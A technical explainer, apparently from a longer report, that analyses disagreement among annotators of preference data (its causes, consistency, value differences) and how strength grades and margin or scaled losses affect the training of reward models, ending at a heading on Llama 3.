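An annotator who gives the same answer twice may be repeating a mistake rather than expressing a preference. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates labelling errors caused by the item, by lasting traits of the annotator and by passing circumstances such as tiredness. In one of its examples, an annotator without medical knowledge twice labels a true claim about vitamin D false. That person would appear perfectly consistent on a retest. The same could happen in preference data if an annotator always rewards confident but wrong medical advice.

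Discussion and clearer instructions are weaker tests of why annotators disagree. OpenAI's researchers nearly always agreed after discussing summaries, but some may have deferred to their colleagues without being persuaded. Clearer instructions can raise agreement whatever caused the disagreement. For example, NVIDIA's rule to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses makes annotators who like detail and annotators who like brevity give the same label, even though their tastes haven't changed.

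### Ten causes of diverging preferences

*Diverging Preferences* is the most detailed study of why annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues looked for causes in pairs where annotators chose opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. These diverging pairs make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

The researchers drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs per dataset, and a pair could have several causes. Three of the researchers then coded another 50 pairs from each dataset to see whether they would assign the same causes.

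| Cause | What the annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
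| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a task or say it is impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a response is wrong, or how much that matters | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset, so a typical diverging pair had one or two causes. They are also approximate. If 38 of 100 pairs involve verbosity, the true share could be between about 29% and 48%.

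Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and format is the second most common in HelpSteer2. When someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one annotator may prefer a 53-word answer and another a 356-word one. Such a difference in preference has little to do with moral outlook.

Values matter more in MultiPref, where safety and the wording of refusals often caused disagreement. One of its prompts is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response lists some while the other rejects the idea. The HelpSteer2 sample had no such cases, so the balance between taste and values depends heavily on which prompts a developer collects.

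In some pairs, annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses. These pairs make up 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and more than a quarter of its diverging pairs, compared with 15% of all pairs in HelpSteer2 and over 60% of its diverging pairs. The share in HelpSteer2 may be higher partly because its preferences come from subtracting separate ratings.

### Can coding causes afterwards rule out noise?

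Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotation errors. Their coding makes this plausible but can't establish it.

None of the ten causes is a mistake by an annotator. The "errors" category covers flaws in the responses, such as invented facts. If one annotator notices a false statement and another misses it, the disagreement goes in that category even though an oversight caused it. A coder who reads only the prompt and the responses also cannot tell when an annotator pressed the wrong button.

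Coders can nearly always find a possible cause of disagreement, because two long responses almost always differ in length or layout. To show that these differences cause disagreement, researchers would also have to code pairs on which annotators agreed. If coders could point to verbosity in 40% of those pairs too, its frequency among the diverging pairs would be little evidence that it causes disagreement.

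Random slips could produce many diverging pairs, depending on how often annotators gave strong grades, so the number of such pairs is not evidence against noise either. If each of MultiPref's four annotators picked the more popular response 84% of the time and otherwise slipped at random, at least one would dissent on about 50% of pairs.

The researchers who coded the causes of disagreement agreed moderately with each other. Cohen's kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. These values suggest that the researchers often noticed the same differences between responses, but they don't show that the annotators based their choices on those differences.

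A better test would follow individual annotators across many prompts. An annotator who prefers brevity should usually choose the shorter response, and one who prefers detail should usually choose the longer one. If annotators' past choices of length don't predict their later ones, the disagreements attributed to verbosity are probably noise. This test requires a record of who made each choice, but it doesn't require repeated pairs.

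### Do people have a preference before they answer?

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite, that many labels are not stable preferences. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no opinion but answered anyway. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference when asked for one, from whatever considerations come to mind.

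The paper distinguishes four kinds of response. A non-attitude comes from an annotator who has no preference. A constructed preference rests on real considerations, but the annotator weighs them differently on different occasions. A measurement artifact comes from a misunderstood or badly designed task. Only the fourth kind, a genuine preference, should reliably stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded.

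Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets to test whether the same person rates similar items consistently. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked with language models and rated the replies on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues called a person's ratings of two similar items inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 cases (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

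The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. The paper gives an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 cases. Since four fifths of them differ by less than 15 points, the inconsistent ones would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average. Yet the 44 that involved the same prompt, response and model differed by only 35.

The researchers classed 25 of the 44 exact repeats as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

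However, they selected these 44 cases because the ratings differed, so the cases don't show how often people rate the same reply consistently. The classification is also partly circular. The coders judged whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could about a greeting, so they classified every inconsistent rating of one as a non-attitude. They inferred a mental state from the text, as did the coders of diverging preferences, who found reasons for both choices when two people disagreed. The coders of inconsistent ratings often concluded that a person who contradicted an earlier answer had no preference.

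Some of the changes also have simpler explanations. PRISM participants saw up to four replies side by side at the start of a conversation, so the same greeting could look better or worse depending on the replies beside it. Kirk and colleagues note that a slider is more demanding than a ranking and adds noise to each person's answers. A slip of 15 points on a slider changes the score but does not necessarily reverse a choice between two responses.

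The PluriHarms test depends on wording, because nobody rated the same prompt twice. It covers only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged three of them to be equivalent in meaning. On those three, a person's two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. In the other four pairs, the researchers expected one prompt to get a higher rating, for example because it asked for more graphic cruelty. These four pairs account for about two thirds of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, so the 29% inconsistency rate on the equivalent pairs is a fairer estimate than the 35.7% across all seven.

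### What happened when researchers removed inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority judgement on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. On average, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points, although the abstract describes the full 13.2-point gap as a shift in the mean rating.

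These results rest on a questionable measure of consistency, which is based on how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on the same theme rather than across repeats of one prompt. Someone who rates every prompt about weapons 100 counts as perfectly consistent, even though someone who rates a history question differently from a request for instructions counts as inconsistent. That could explain why consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings (the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was -0.65). Filtering by this measure may also have removed the people who made the finest distinctions.

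Changes of verdict were also likely because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, on which the majority can change if only a few people leave the panel. The 18.6% therefore shows that the choice of annotators can matter a great deal for contested prompts, but it is weak evidence that unstable preferences cause the problem.

### The same people and items in two formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev come closer to separating the effects of items, people and task format, because they had the same annotators compare responses directly and rate each one on its own. They treated the response with the higher rating as the preferred one.

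| Who is compared | Same answer, counting ties | Opposite responses preferred | Weighted kappa for direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, direct comparison | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| Two people, separate ratings | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| One person, across the two formats | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

People agreed with themselves across formats only a little more than they agreed with someone else within one format. Much of the disagreement between two annotators could therefore arise even if one person gave both judgements. Lasting differences between people may still play a part, because changing the format probably lowers self-agreement. If the same person answered the same question twice in the same format, self-agreement should be above 0.50.

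How much two people disagreed depended only weakly on the item. Dsouza and Kovatchev found a correlation of only 0.2 between how much two people disagreed about an item in one format and how much they disagreed in the other. But the items that caused large disagreements in each format overlapped by about a quarter, more than the 11% or so expected by chance, so some items do seem harder than others.

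The instructions may have added to the disagreement. The researchers deliberately kept them general and didn't define "quality", so one annotator could reward caution and another a complete answer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeated labels can't detect this problem. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive will each be consistent, even though they are judging different things.

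### When both responses are acceptable

Forcing annotators to choose between two responses can make them look more divided than they are. Two annotators may both find responses A and B acceptable, but if one slightly prefers A and the other B, the data record a disagreement.

Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each prompt with three responses and could mark as many as they liked as acceptable. They accepted more than one response 70% of the time. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants.

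The researchers call this a hidden consensus, which a system that keeps only the most popular response would miss. But participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each judgement were an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have two or more responses with majority support, close to the observed 79%. The figure therefore reflects how readily participants accepted responses and doesn't show that they agreed on which ones deserved approval.

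Their tolerance still matters for preference data. If people find most responses acceptable, many opposite choices in a forced comparison may come from small differences in taste. When a dataset records only which response won, researchers can't distinguish these disagreements from ones where each annotator finds the other's choice unacceptable.

### How much do moral and political values explain?

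In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found that moral principles favoured opposite responses in only 15 to 20% of comparisons. They took 21 principles for chatbots that another project had collected from the public, and had GPT-4o judge which response in each pair followed each principle better. The pairs came from Anthropic's harmlessness data and a safety dataset from Peking University (PKU). In the other 80 to 85%, either no principle favoured a response or all those that did favoured the same one.

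Even when the principles agreed on the better response, annotators chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU's. If two people independently went against the principles 28.9% of the time, they would agree on only 59% of these pairs, so annotators could often disagree even when the principles don't conflict.

Some of these choices may be mistakes, but others may follow a principle that isn't on the list. GPT-4o's judgement is also open to dispute, since two other language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, went against its consensus in 9.3% and 15.6% of cases on the Anthropic data. The results suggest that value conflicts are not the main source of disagreement in safety data, but don't show that all the remaining disagreement is error.

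Annotators' backgrounds explain little of the variation in how harmful they find a prompt. In PluriHarms, where all 100 people rated the same 150 prompts, Li and colleagues found that features of the prompts explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. Annotators who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ratings, while those who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher ones.

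Weak effects of background don't rule out strong personal values. Two people of the same age, education and politics can still disagree about whether an assistant should discuss self-harm. But participants rated each prompt only once, so the study can't separate such convictions from wavering judgement.

Studies across several countries find large differences in what people choose. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries and talked with 21 models, often about values or controversial subjects. Kirk and colleagues report that differences in preference persist even when the subject is the same. One group of near-identical prompts, asking whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Among participants in the United States, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of beating three others picked at random.

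The researchers conclude that no single model will satisfy everyone. The 45% figure supports that conclusion less directly than it seems. With four models to choose from, random choices would give each a 25% chance, and a model that is best on average can still be chosen less than half the time if people waver or if it sometimes gives a poor answer. Participants' stated preferences are a clearer sign of lasting differences. Most agreed that facts and fluency matter, but their answers varied widely on whether a model should reflect their own values.

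Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested this more directly by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four responses each, three of them written or edited to express different values. Some contrasted traditional with secular values, and others economic and physical security with individual freedom. Preferences varied widely within every country, so nationality alone doesn't reliably predict what someone will choose.

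Part of that variation must be chance. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged a person's scores for each contrast. About seven of the 20 prompts concerned each of these two contrasts. People who picked at random among the three edited responses would also have averages centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. To test for stable values, researchers could check whether a person's choices on half the prompts predict their choices on the other half.

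The study's other main finding is that ordinary language models rarely gave annotators a choice between values. When the researchers drew four responses from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values on only 15% of prompts, on average. When they asked a model for four responses that represented diverse values, the figure was 60%. If both responses in a pair express much the same outlook, annotators can disagree only about matters such as length, format or accuracy. Taste may therefore dominate existing data as much because of what models write as because of what people care about.

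Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the more varied responses to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator took part in 26 conversations. Researchers can use these records to test whether an annotator who favours traditional answers on one subject also does so on others.

### Does a different grade mean different values?

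Two annotators who prefer the same response may still give it a 1 and a 3. They may use the scale differently, care about different things or simply waver. In this invented example, three annotators prefer the same response in each pair but grade the differences differently:

| Preferred response | Hana | Luis | Mei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct date over wrong date | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Short answer over long answer | 2 | 1 | 2 |
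| Refusal over risky advice | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Luis always gives one point less than Hana, so he probably just uses the scale more cautiously. Mei's average lies between theirs, but she ranks the pairs differently and seems to care more about safety than accuracy. The last pair alone, where Luis gives a 1 and Mei a 3, isn't enough to distinguish these two kinds of disagreement. Rescaling would bring Luis's grades into line with Hana's but wouldn't remove Mei's disagreement.

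Differences in how annotators use the scale can't explain strong preferences in opposite directions. An annotator who exaggerates may turn a 1 into a 3, but not into a -3. The pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with strong preferences on both sides must involve a real difference in priorities or a mistake.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) separates these sources for another kind of rating, in which three annotators scored emojis that language models had produced for sentences. Of the variation that the study attributed to annotators, sentences and chance, 29.1% came from some annotators giving higher ratings than others overall. Another 22.9% came from annotators disagreeing about which sentences deserved higher ratings, and 32.6% was residual noise. If strength grades behave similarly, rescaling would remove a good part of the disagreement but far from all of it.

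The comparison is loose, because three annotators are too few to show how people in general use a scale. Rating habits also affect preference grades differently. An annotator who rates everything low lowers both scores in a pair equally, so the difference stays the same. An annotator who tends to stretch or compress differences does distort the strength grade.

The same annotator can rate the same pair of responses differently the second time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some of the pairs again after a delay and in reverse order. They repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Between a fifth and a third of the ratings changed, even though the question was fairly neutral. Judging how much better a response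 is may be harder still, but the sample is too small for a reliable comparison.

Differences between groups are as ambiguous as those between individuals. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) tested whether people of different ages and personalities used a set of questions about hate speech in the same way. It found that they did not, but cautions that these patterns don't directly show how people's beliefs differ. The milder grades from one of NVIDIA's vendors are similarly ambiguous, since they could also reflect a real difference in what its annotators value.

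Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having all annotators grade the same set of pairs twice, some weeks apart. If one person's grades are consistently more extreme than another's but follow the same order, the two are using the scale differently. If two annotators order the pairs differently and each keeps the same order in both sessions, they have different priorities or read the criteria differently, and asking them to explain their grades could help to show which. Grades that change between sessions without any pattern contain noise, and averaging more of them would reduce it.

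## What does an unreliable grade do to training with margins?

When a developer uses strength grades as margins, unreliable grades inflate the differences between scores, and the inflation is proportionally largest on pairs that people disagree about. Multiplying the loss by the grade avoids this inflation but gives more weight to annotators who tend to grade their preferences as strong. The harm from an unreliable grade therefore depends on the loss and the kind of error.

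### How a margin changes the loss

Meta trained Llama 2's reward models with the ordinary ranking loss, but first subtracted a margin from the score difference:

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

Here Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and $m$ is the margin. Meta tried two sets of margins:

| Strength grade | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 |
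| Better | 2/3 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 |

If the chosen response leads by 1 point, the ordinary loss is 0.31. A margin of 3 raises the loss to 2.13, which is the ordinary loss when the chosen response trails by 2 points.

A margin of 3 is a strict requirement, since an ordinary reward model that scores one response 3 points above the other predicts that 95% of people prefer the higher-scoring response.

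The gradient of the loss determines how hard a single comparison pushes the two scores apart. Its size is

$$\left|\frac{dL}{d\Delta}\right| = 1 - \sigma(\Delta - m) = \sigma(m - \Delta)$$

At a score difference of 0.5, the push is 0.378 without a margin, 0.622 with a margin of 1, 0.818 with 2 and 0.924 with 3. If the annotator picked the wrong response and called it "significantly better" (a margin of 3), the push in the wrong direction is about 2.4 times as large as in the ordinary loss.

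The margin loss also keeps pushing for longer. Once the wrong response leads by 3 points, the margin loss still pushes with 0.50, while the ordinary loss pushes with only 0.05 and has almost stopped widening the gap. But if the reward model has learned from other comparisons to score the wrong response 3 points lower than the other one, the push is 0.95 without a margin and just under 1 with it. The margin therefore makes a wrong label more harmful mainly when the model has learned too little from other comparisons to counteract the label.

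### What margins do when people disagree

Suppose a share $q$ of labels favours response A, and all labels have the same margin. With $d$ for A's score minus B's, the average loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(d-m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d-m)$$

It is lowest when the pushes from the two sides balance:

$$q\,\sigma(m-d) = (1-q)\,\sigma(m+d)$$

Solving for $d$ gives

$$e^{d} = \frac{(2q-1)e^{m} + \sqrt{(2q-1)^2e^{2m} + 4q(1-q)}}{2(1-q)}$$

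Without a margin, this reduces to $d = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log-odds of human preference, so the share of people who prefer A can be calculated from the score difference. That calculation no longer gives the correct share when a margin is added. The table shows the best score difference for three levels of agreement and, in brackets, the share of people who would prefer A under the Bradley-Terry model.

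| Share who prefer A | No margin | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 (55%) | 0.37 (59%) | 1.55 (83%) |
| 83.6% | 1.63 (84%) | 2.45 (92%) | 4.41 (99%) |
| 95% | 2.94 (95%) | 3.90 (98%) | 5.89 (99.7%) |

The middle row uses the share that would produce InstructGPT's agreement rate if all pairs were equally hard. With a margin of 3, the scores imply a share of about 99% instead of 84%.

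Dividing all the scores by a constant wouldn't fix this, because a margin of 3 doesn't increase the score differences by the same factor. It doubles the difference for the 95% pair, but multiplies it by 2.7 for the 83.6% pair and by nearly 8 for the 55% pair. Accurate grades would limit the distortion if annotators mostly gave contested pairs the lowest grade, which has no margin. The distortion is large when a contested pair receives top grades.

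These are the values at which training would settle if it had many labels for each pair and could fit them exactly. In practice, reward models are usually trained on one label per pair, and training stops earlier. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained their Bradley-Terry models for one pass over the data because more passes led to overfitting. The figures therefore show which way margins push the scores, and Meta did find more extreme scores with margins than without.

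### Multiplying the loss by the grade

Wang and colleagues proposed a different way to use grades, the scaled loss:

$$L = -g\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

Here $g$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The result is the same as repeating a "much better" comparison three times in the data. The best score difference is

$$d = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{\bar g_A}{\bar g_B}$$

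where $\bar g_A$ and $\bar g_B$ are the average grades of the labels that favour A and B. If the grades have nothing to do with direction, the two averages are equal and the second term vanishes. The best difference for the 83.6% pair stays at 1.63, even if the annotators chose their grades by rolling dice.

Random grades still waste data, because they make some labels count more than others for no reason. If grades of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, the fitted score difference varies as much as it would with 14% fewer labels, all weighted equally.

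The waste grows with the spread of the multipliers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes INF-ORM, a reward model trained with multipliers of 1, 3 and 10, based on GPT-4o's grades of the pairs. If those grades were random and equally common, the waste would be 41%.

When grades depend on direction, the scaled loss changes the best difference between the two scores. For the pair with 83.6% agreement, if the majority's average grade is 2 and the minority's is 1, the best difference rises from 1.63 to 2.32, which corresponds to 91% agreement.

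The same change has little effect with the margin loss. With a margin of 2 for both sides, the best score difference is 3.42, and lowering the minority's margin to 1 raises it only to 3.43. Because the scores strongly favor the response the minority rejected, the gradient from each minority label is close to its maximum size of 1 with either margin.

The table shows how hard one top-graded comparison pushes under each loss.

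| Lead of the response the annotator chose | Ordinary loss | Margin of 3 | Loss multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| -0.5 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1.87 |
| -3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

Wang and colleagues criticise the margin loss for penalising correct predictions. When the chosen response leads by 1 point and the grade is 3, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They warn that such a high margin loss could move the model away from a correct prediction.

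But training follows the gradient, not the value of the loss. In this example, the gradients are similar (0.88 and 0.81), and both widen the lead that the chosen response already has. Their objection is stronger for larger leads. At a lead of 3 points, the margin loss still has a considerable gradient on a pair that the model already ranks correctly, which could make the model fit other pairs less well.

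They also expect the scaled loss to resist annotation errors, because they think people make more mistakes about slight preferences, which get the least weight. This requires that annotators rarely give a strong grade when they choose the wrong response. That may be true of NVIDIA's filtered data, but in Dsouza and Kovatchev's unfiltered comparisons, when annotators preferred opposite responses, at least one usually chose "much better". If that grade favors the wrong response and the reward model already scores the other response 3 points higher, the scaled loss pushes the scores the wrong way nearly three times as hard as the margin loss does.

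### Random mistakes in the grade

Suppose 83.6% of annotators prefer A and every annotator should choose "slightly better", which has a large margin of 1. The best score difference is then 2.45. If one in five labels is mistakenly "significantly better", whichever response the annotator prefers, the difference rises to 3.02. The opposite mistake has less effect. If every annotator should choose "significantly better" and one in five labels is mistakenly "slightly better", the difference falls from 4.41 to 4.18.

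Mistakenly strong grades affect training more than mistakenly weak ones. Once A's lead exceeds 1 point, labels with a margin of 1 lose their effect, but those with a margin of 3 continue to widen the gap. Random errors therefore don't cancel out, even if high and low grades are equally common. If every label for this pair were randomly given one of Llama 2's four large margins, the best difference would be 3.29, compared with 2.93 if they all had the average margin of 1.5.

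In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much grade errors matter. Their reward model learns the boundaries between grades instead of using fixed margins. They trained it on HelpSteer2's grades, including grades of 0, after corrupting between a quarter and all of them. They then measured its accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses.

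| Share of labels corrupted | Moved one grade up or down | Replaced by a random grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one grade made no clear difference, while replacing every label at random left the model close to chance. This is probably because a one-grade move never reverses a preference on this scale, since a 1 becomes either 0 or 2, whereas a random replacement points the opposite way three times in seven. Errors in direction therefore seem to cause most of the harm.

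The experiment doesn't show that the margin loss would be equally robust, because a model that learns its own boundaries can adjust them to the noise. Each condition also appears to be a single training run, and accuracy was higher when all labels were moved than when three quarters were, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

### Annotators who use the scale differently

Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-grade moves "systematic", but they moved each label up or down with equal probability. They did not test errors that consistently go in one direction, such as those of an annotator who always exaggerates.

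Suppose two annotators judge different pairs, and the cautious one labels every clear win "slightly better" while the emphatic one labels every clear win "significantly better". At 83.6% agreement, the margin loss would be lowest at a difference of 2.45 for the cautious annotator's pairs and 4.41 for the emphatic annotator's pairs.

Averaging grades over many annotators helps only if each kind of prompt gets a similar mix of annotators. If one of HelpSteer3's vendors gave stronger grades than the other out of habit, the code prompts it graded would have too much influence on a language model trained on the resulting scores.

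Under the scaled loss, the emphatic annotator's judgements count three times as much as the cautious one's. This does little harm if the two have the same tastes. But if the emphatic annotator prefers long answers, the reward model will favour length more than the annotators as a group do.

Developers can correct such habits if they know who gave each grade. *PEBS* (2026) addresses the same problem for scores from 0 to 100. Some annotators compress the scale, others stretch it and others shift it up or down, so pooled scores reflect these habits as well as the quality of the responses. The method estimates a separate correction for each annotator and pulls it towards the group's average, so that a few unusual scores don't lead to an extreme correction.

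### Strong preferences on both sides

Correcting the scale doesn't help when annotators really want different things. Suppose three of five annotators find A much better and the other two find B much better. The ordinary loss gives a difference of 0.41, which correctly implies that 60% prefer A. The scaled loss gives the same result, because both sides have the same average grade. A margin of 3 raises the difference to 2.32, which implies that 91% prefer A.

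This effect occurs unless opinion is exactly tied. Even when opinion is split 51 to 49, a margin of 3 raises the best score difference from 0.04 to 0.41.

In practice, reward model scores can hide such splits even without margins. Zhang and colleagues trained models on every annotator's label, with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and with a regression on individual ratings. The models still gave diverging pairs score differences similar to those of high-agreement pairs. So removing the margins would not be enough to make scores reflect disagreement, although in theory adding them makes the problem worse.

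If a minority of annotators says "much better" and the majority says "slightly better", the scaled loss ranks the minority's choice higher once the minority has more than 25% of the labels. With INF-ORM's multipliers of 10 and 1, about 9% is enough. Under the margin loss, with margins of 3 and 1, the minority needs more than 43%.

Whether that is an error depends on what the grades mean. If a quarter of users would find an answer offensive and the rest only slightly prefer it, a developer may want the strong objections to prevail. If that quarter just uses the top grade more freely, the majority's preference is overruled only because a minority uses the scale differently. The developer can't tell the two cases apart from the grades alone.

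### Why equal steps are an assumption

Llama 2's two sets of margins both have equal steps, while INF-ORM's values of 1, 3 and 10 make the upper step much larger than the lower one. The annotators' grades give only an order, so neither spacing comes from the annotators.

The accuracies of Llama 2's helpfulness model are rough evidence that the steps between grades are unequal. In log-odds, its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons is 0.19 for the lowest grade, then 0.44, 0.73 and 1.43, so the last step is more than twice as large as either of the others. However, these figures also depend on the model, which Meta had trained with margins, so they don't establish the right spacing.

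The choice of margin matters because it largely determines the differences between scores. For the 83.6% pair, raising the margin from 2 to 3 raises the best score difference by almost 1 point, from 3.42 to 4.41. Evenly spaced scores after such training are therefore not evidence that annotators meant the grades to be evenly spaced.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that fixed margins have no underlying model of how people assign grades. Their alternative divides the range of possible score differences into intervals, one for each grade, and learns the boundaries together with the scores:

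$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - \Delta)$$

Here Δ is the score difference between the two responses, taken in a fixed order. Grades run from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, and $\zeta_k$ is the upper boundary of grade $k$. The steps between grades can then be unequal, but all annotators share one set of boundaries, so the model would not correct for an individual who exaggerates.

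Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose using relative judgements instead of numerical grades. An annotator sees two comparisons and says which preference is stronger. The current score difference for the weaker preference then serves as the margin for the stronger one. This method needs no assumption about the spacing between grades, and an annotator's tendency to exaggerate should matter less. However, the main experiments derived the answers from language models' ratings, so they don't show how reliably people can make these judgements.

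### Does a margin have to model probability?

Defenders of margins can reply that these calculations use the wrong standard for the loss, because a margin may help a reward model judge new responses even if it distorts the probabilities. Chittepu and colleagues point to support vector machines, which often generalise well because they place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that the ordinary loss ignores differences in quality between pairs and can therefore overfit noisy data.

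*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* gives the margin loss a more precise meaning. If each response has a score plus random noise, σ(Δ - m) is the probability that the chosen response outscores the other by more than $m$, which differs from the probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response. For two responses with equal scores and a margin of 3, each has a 4.7% chance of outscoring the other by that much. In the remaining 90.5% of cases neither does, but an annotator still has to choose one. The paper therefore presents its loss as a training objective, not as a model of how people grade.

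This is a good defence when a developer only uses the reward model to pick the better of two responses. If both sides have the same margin, the best score difference favours the majority's choice however large the margin is, so the developer would make the same choice with or without a margin.

Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the difference. When annotators split 55 to 45 on a pair and both sides give top grades, the difference is 1.55. When 83.6% agree but everyone calls the preferred response "negligibly better", it is 1.63. The language model would gain almost as much reward from satisfying a bare majority as from satisfying a large one.

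The generalisation argument also supports using margins in general more than it supports basing them on human grades. A developer could subtract the same margin from every comparison without asking annotators about preference strength. Varying the margin by grade makes sense only if the grades identify the pairs that deserve a larger gap.

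## Have strength grades made trained models better?

Strength grades have made reward models slightly more accurate in published tests, mainly on pairs with a clear winner. There is less evidence that they improve the language models trained afterwards. The studies that reported larger gains in 2025 and 2026 inferred strength from AI scores or from agreement between annotators, or changed other parts of training at the same time.

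### What margins did for Llama 2

Meta trained three versions of Llama 2's helpfulness reward model, one with no margin, one with small margins of up to 1, and one with large margins of up to 3. It tested each on comparisons held out from training.

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
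| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Small margins raised average accuracy by 0.5 percentage points and large ones by 0.4. Accuracy rose most at the top grade, by 1.3 points with small margins and 1.6 with large ones. At the lowest grade, accuracy with large margins was 0.2 points lower than without margins and 0.7 lower than with small ones.

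The average gain is close to what chance could produce. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 weekly batches, so the gain is at most 70 comparisons out of 14,000. If two versions of the model disagreed on a tenth of the test set, the choice of test comparisons alone would produce accuracy gaps of up to about half a point 95% of the time. Accuracy at the lowest grade also rose by 0.5 points with small margins. Those pairs have a margin of 0 either way, so the change must come from chance or from what the model learned on other pairs.

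Meta argued that accuracy on pairs of clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model, which would make the trade-off worthwhile. But these pairs, on which margins helped most, became rarer as the project went on. The share of "negligibly better / unsure" grades rose sharply from batch to batch while the share of "significantly better" grades fell, because the chat models improved and annotators found it harder to choose between two good answers.

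Margins also pushed scores on the test set towards two extremes, and large margins did so more strongly. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts and suggested more work on calibration. In a separate check, three people rated each answer on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' average scores rose with the ratings. However, the check doesn't show whether the difference between two answers' scores correctly predicts the share of people who prefer one to the other.

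Meta compared only these three versions. A fourth with the same margin on every pair would have shown whether the model benefited from the grades or from having to score the two responses further apart.

### Llama 3 dropped the margin but kept the grades

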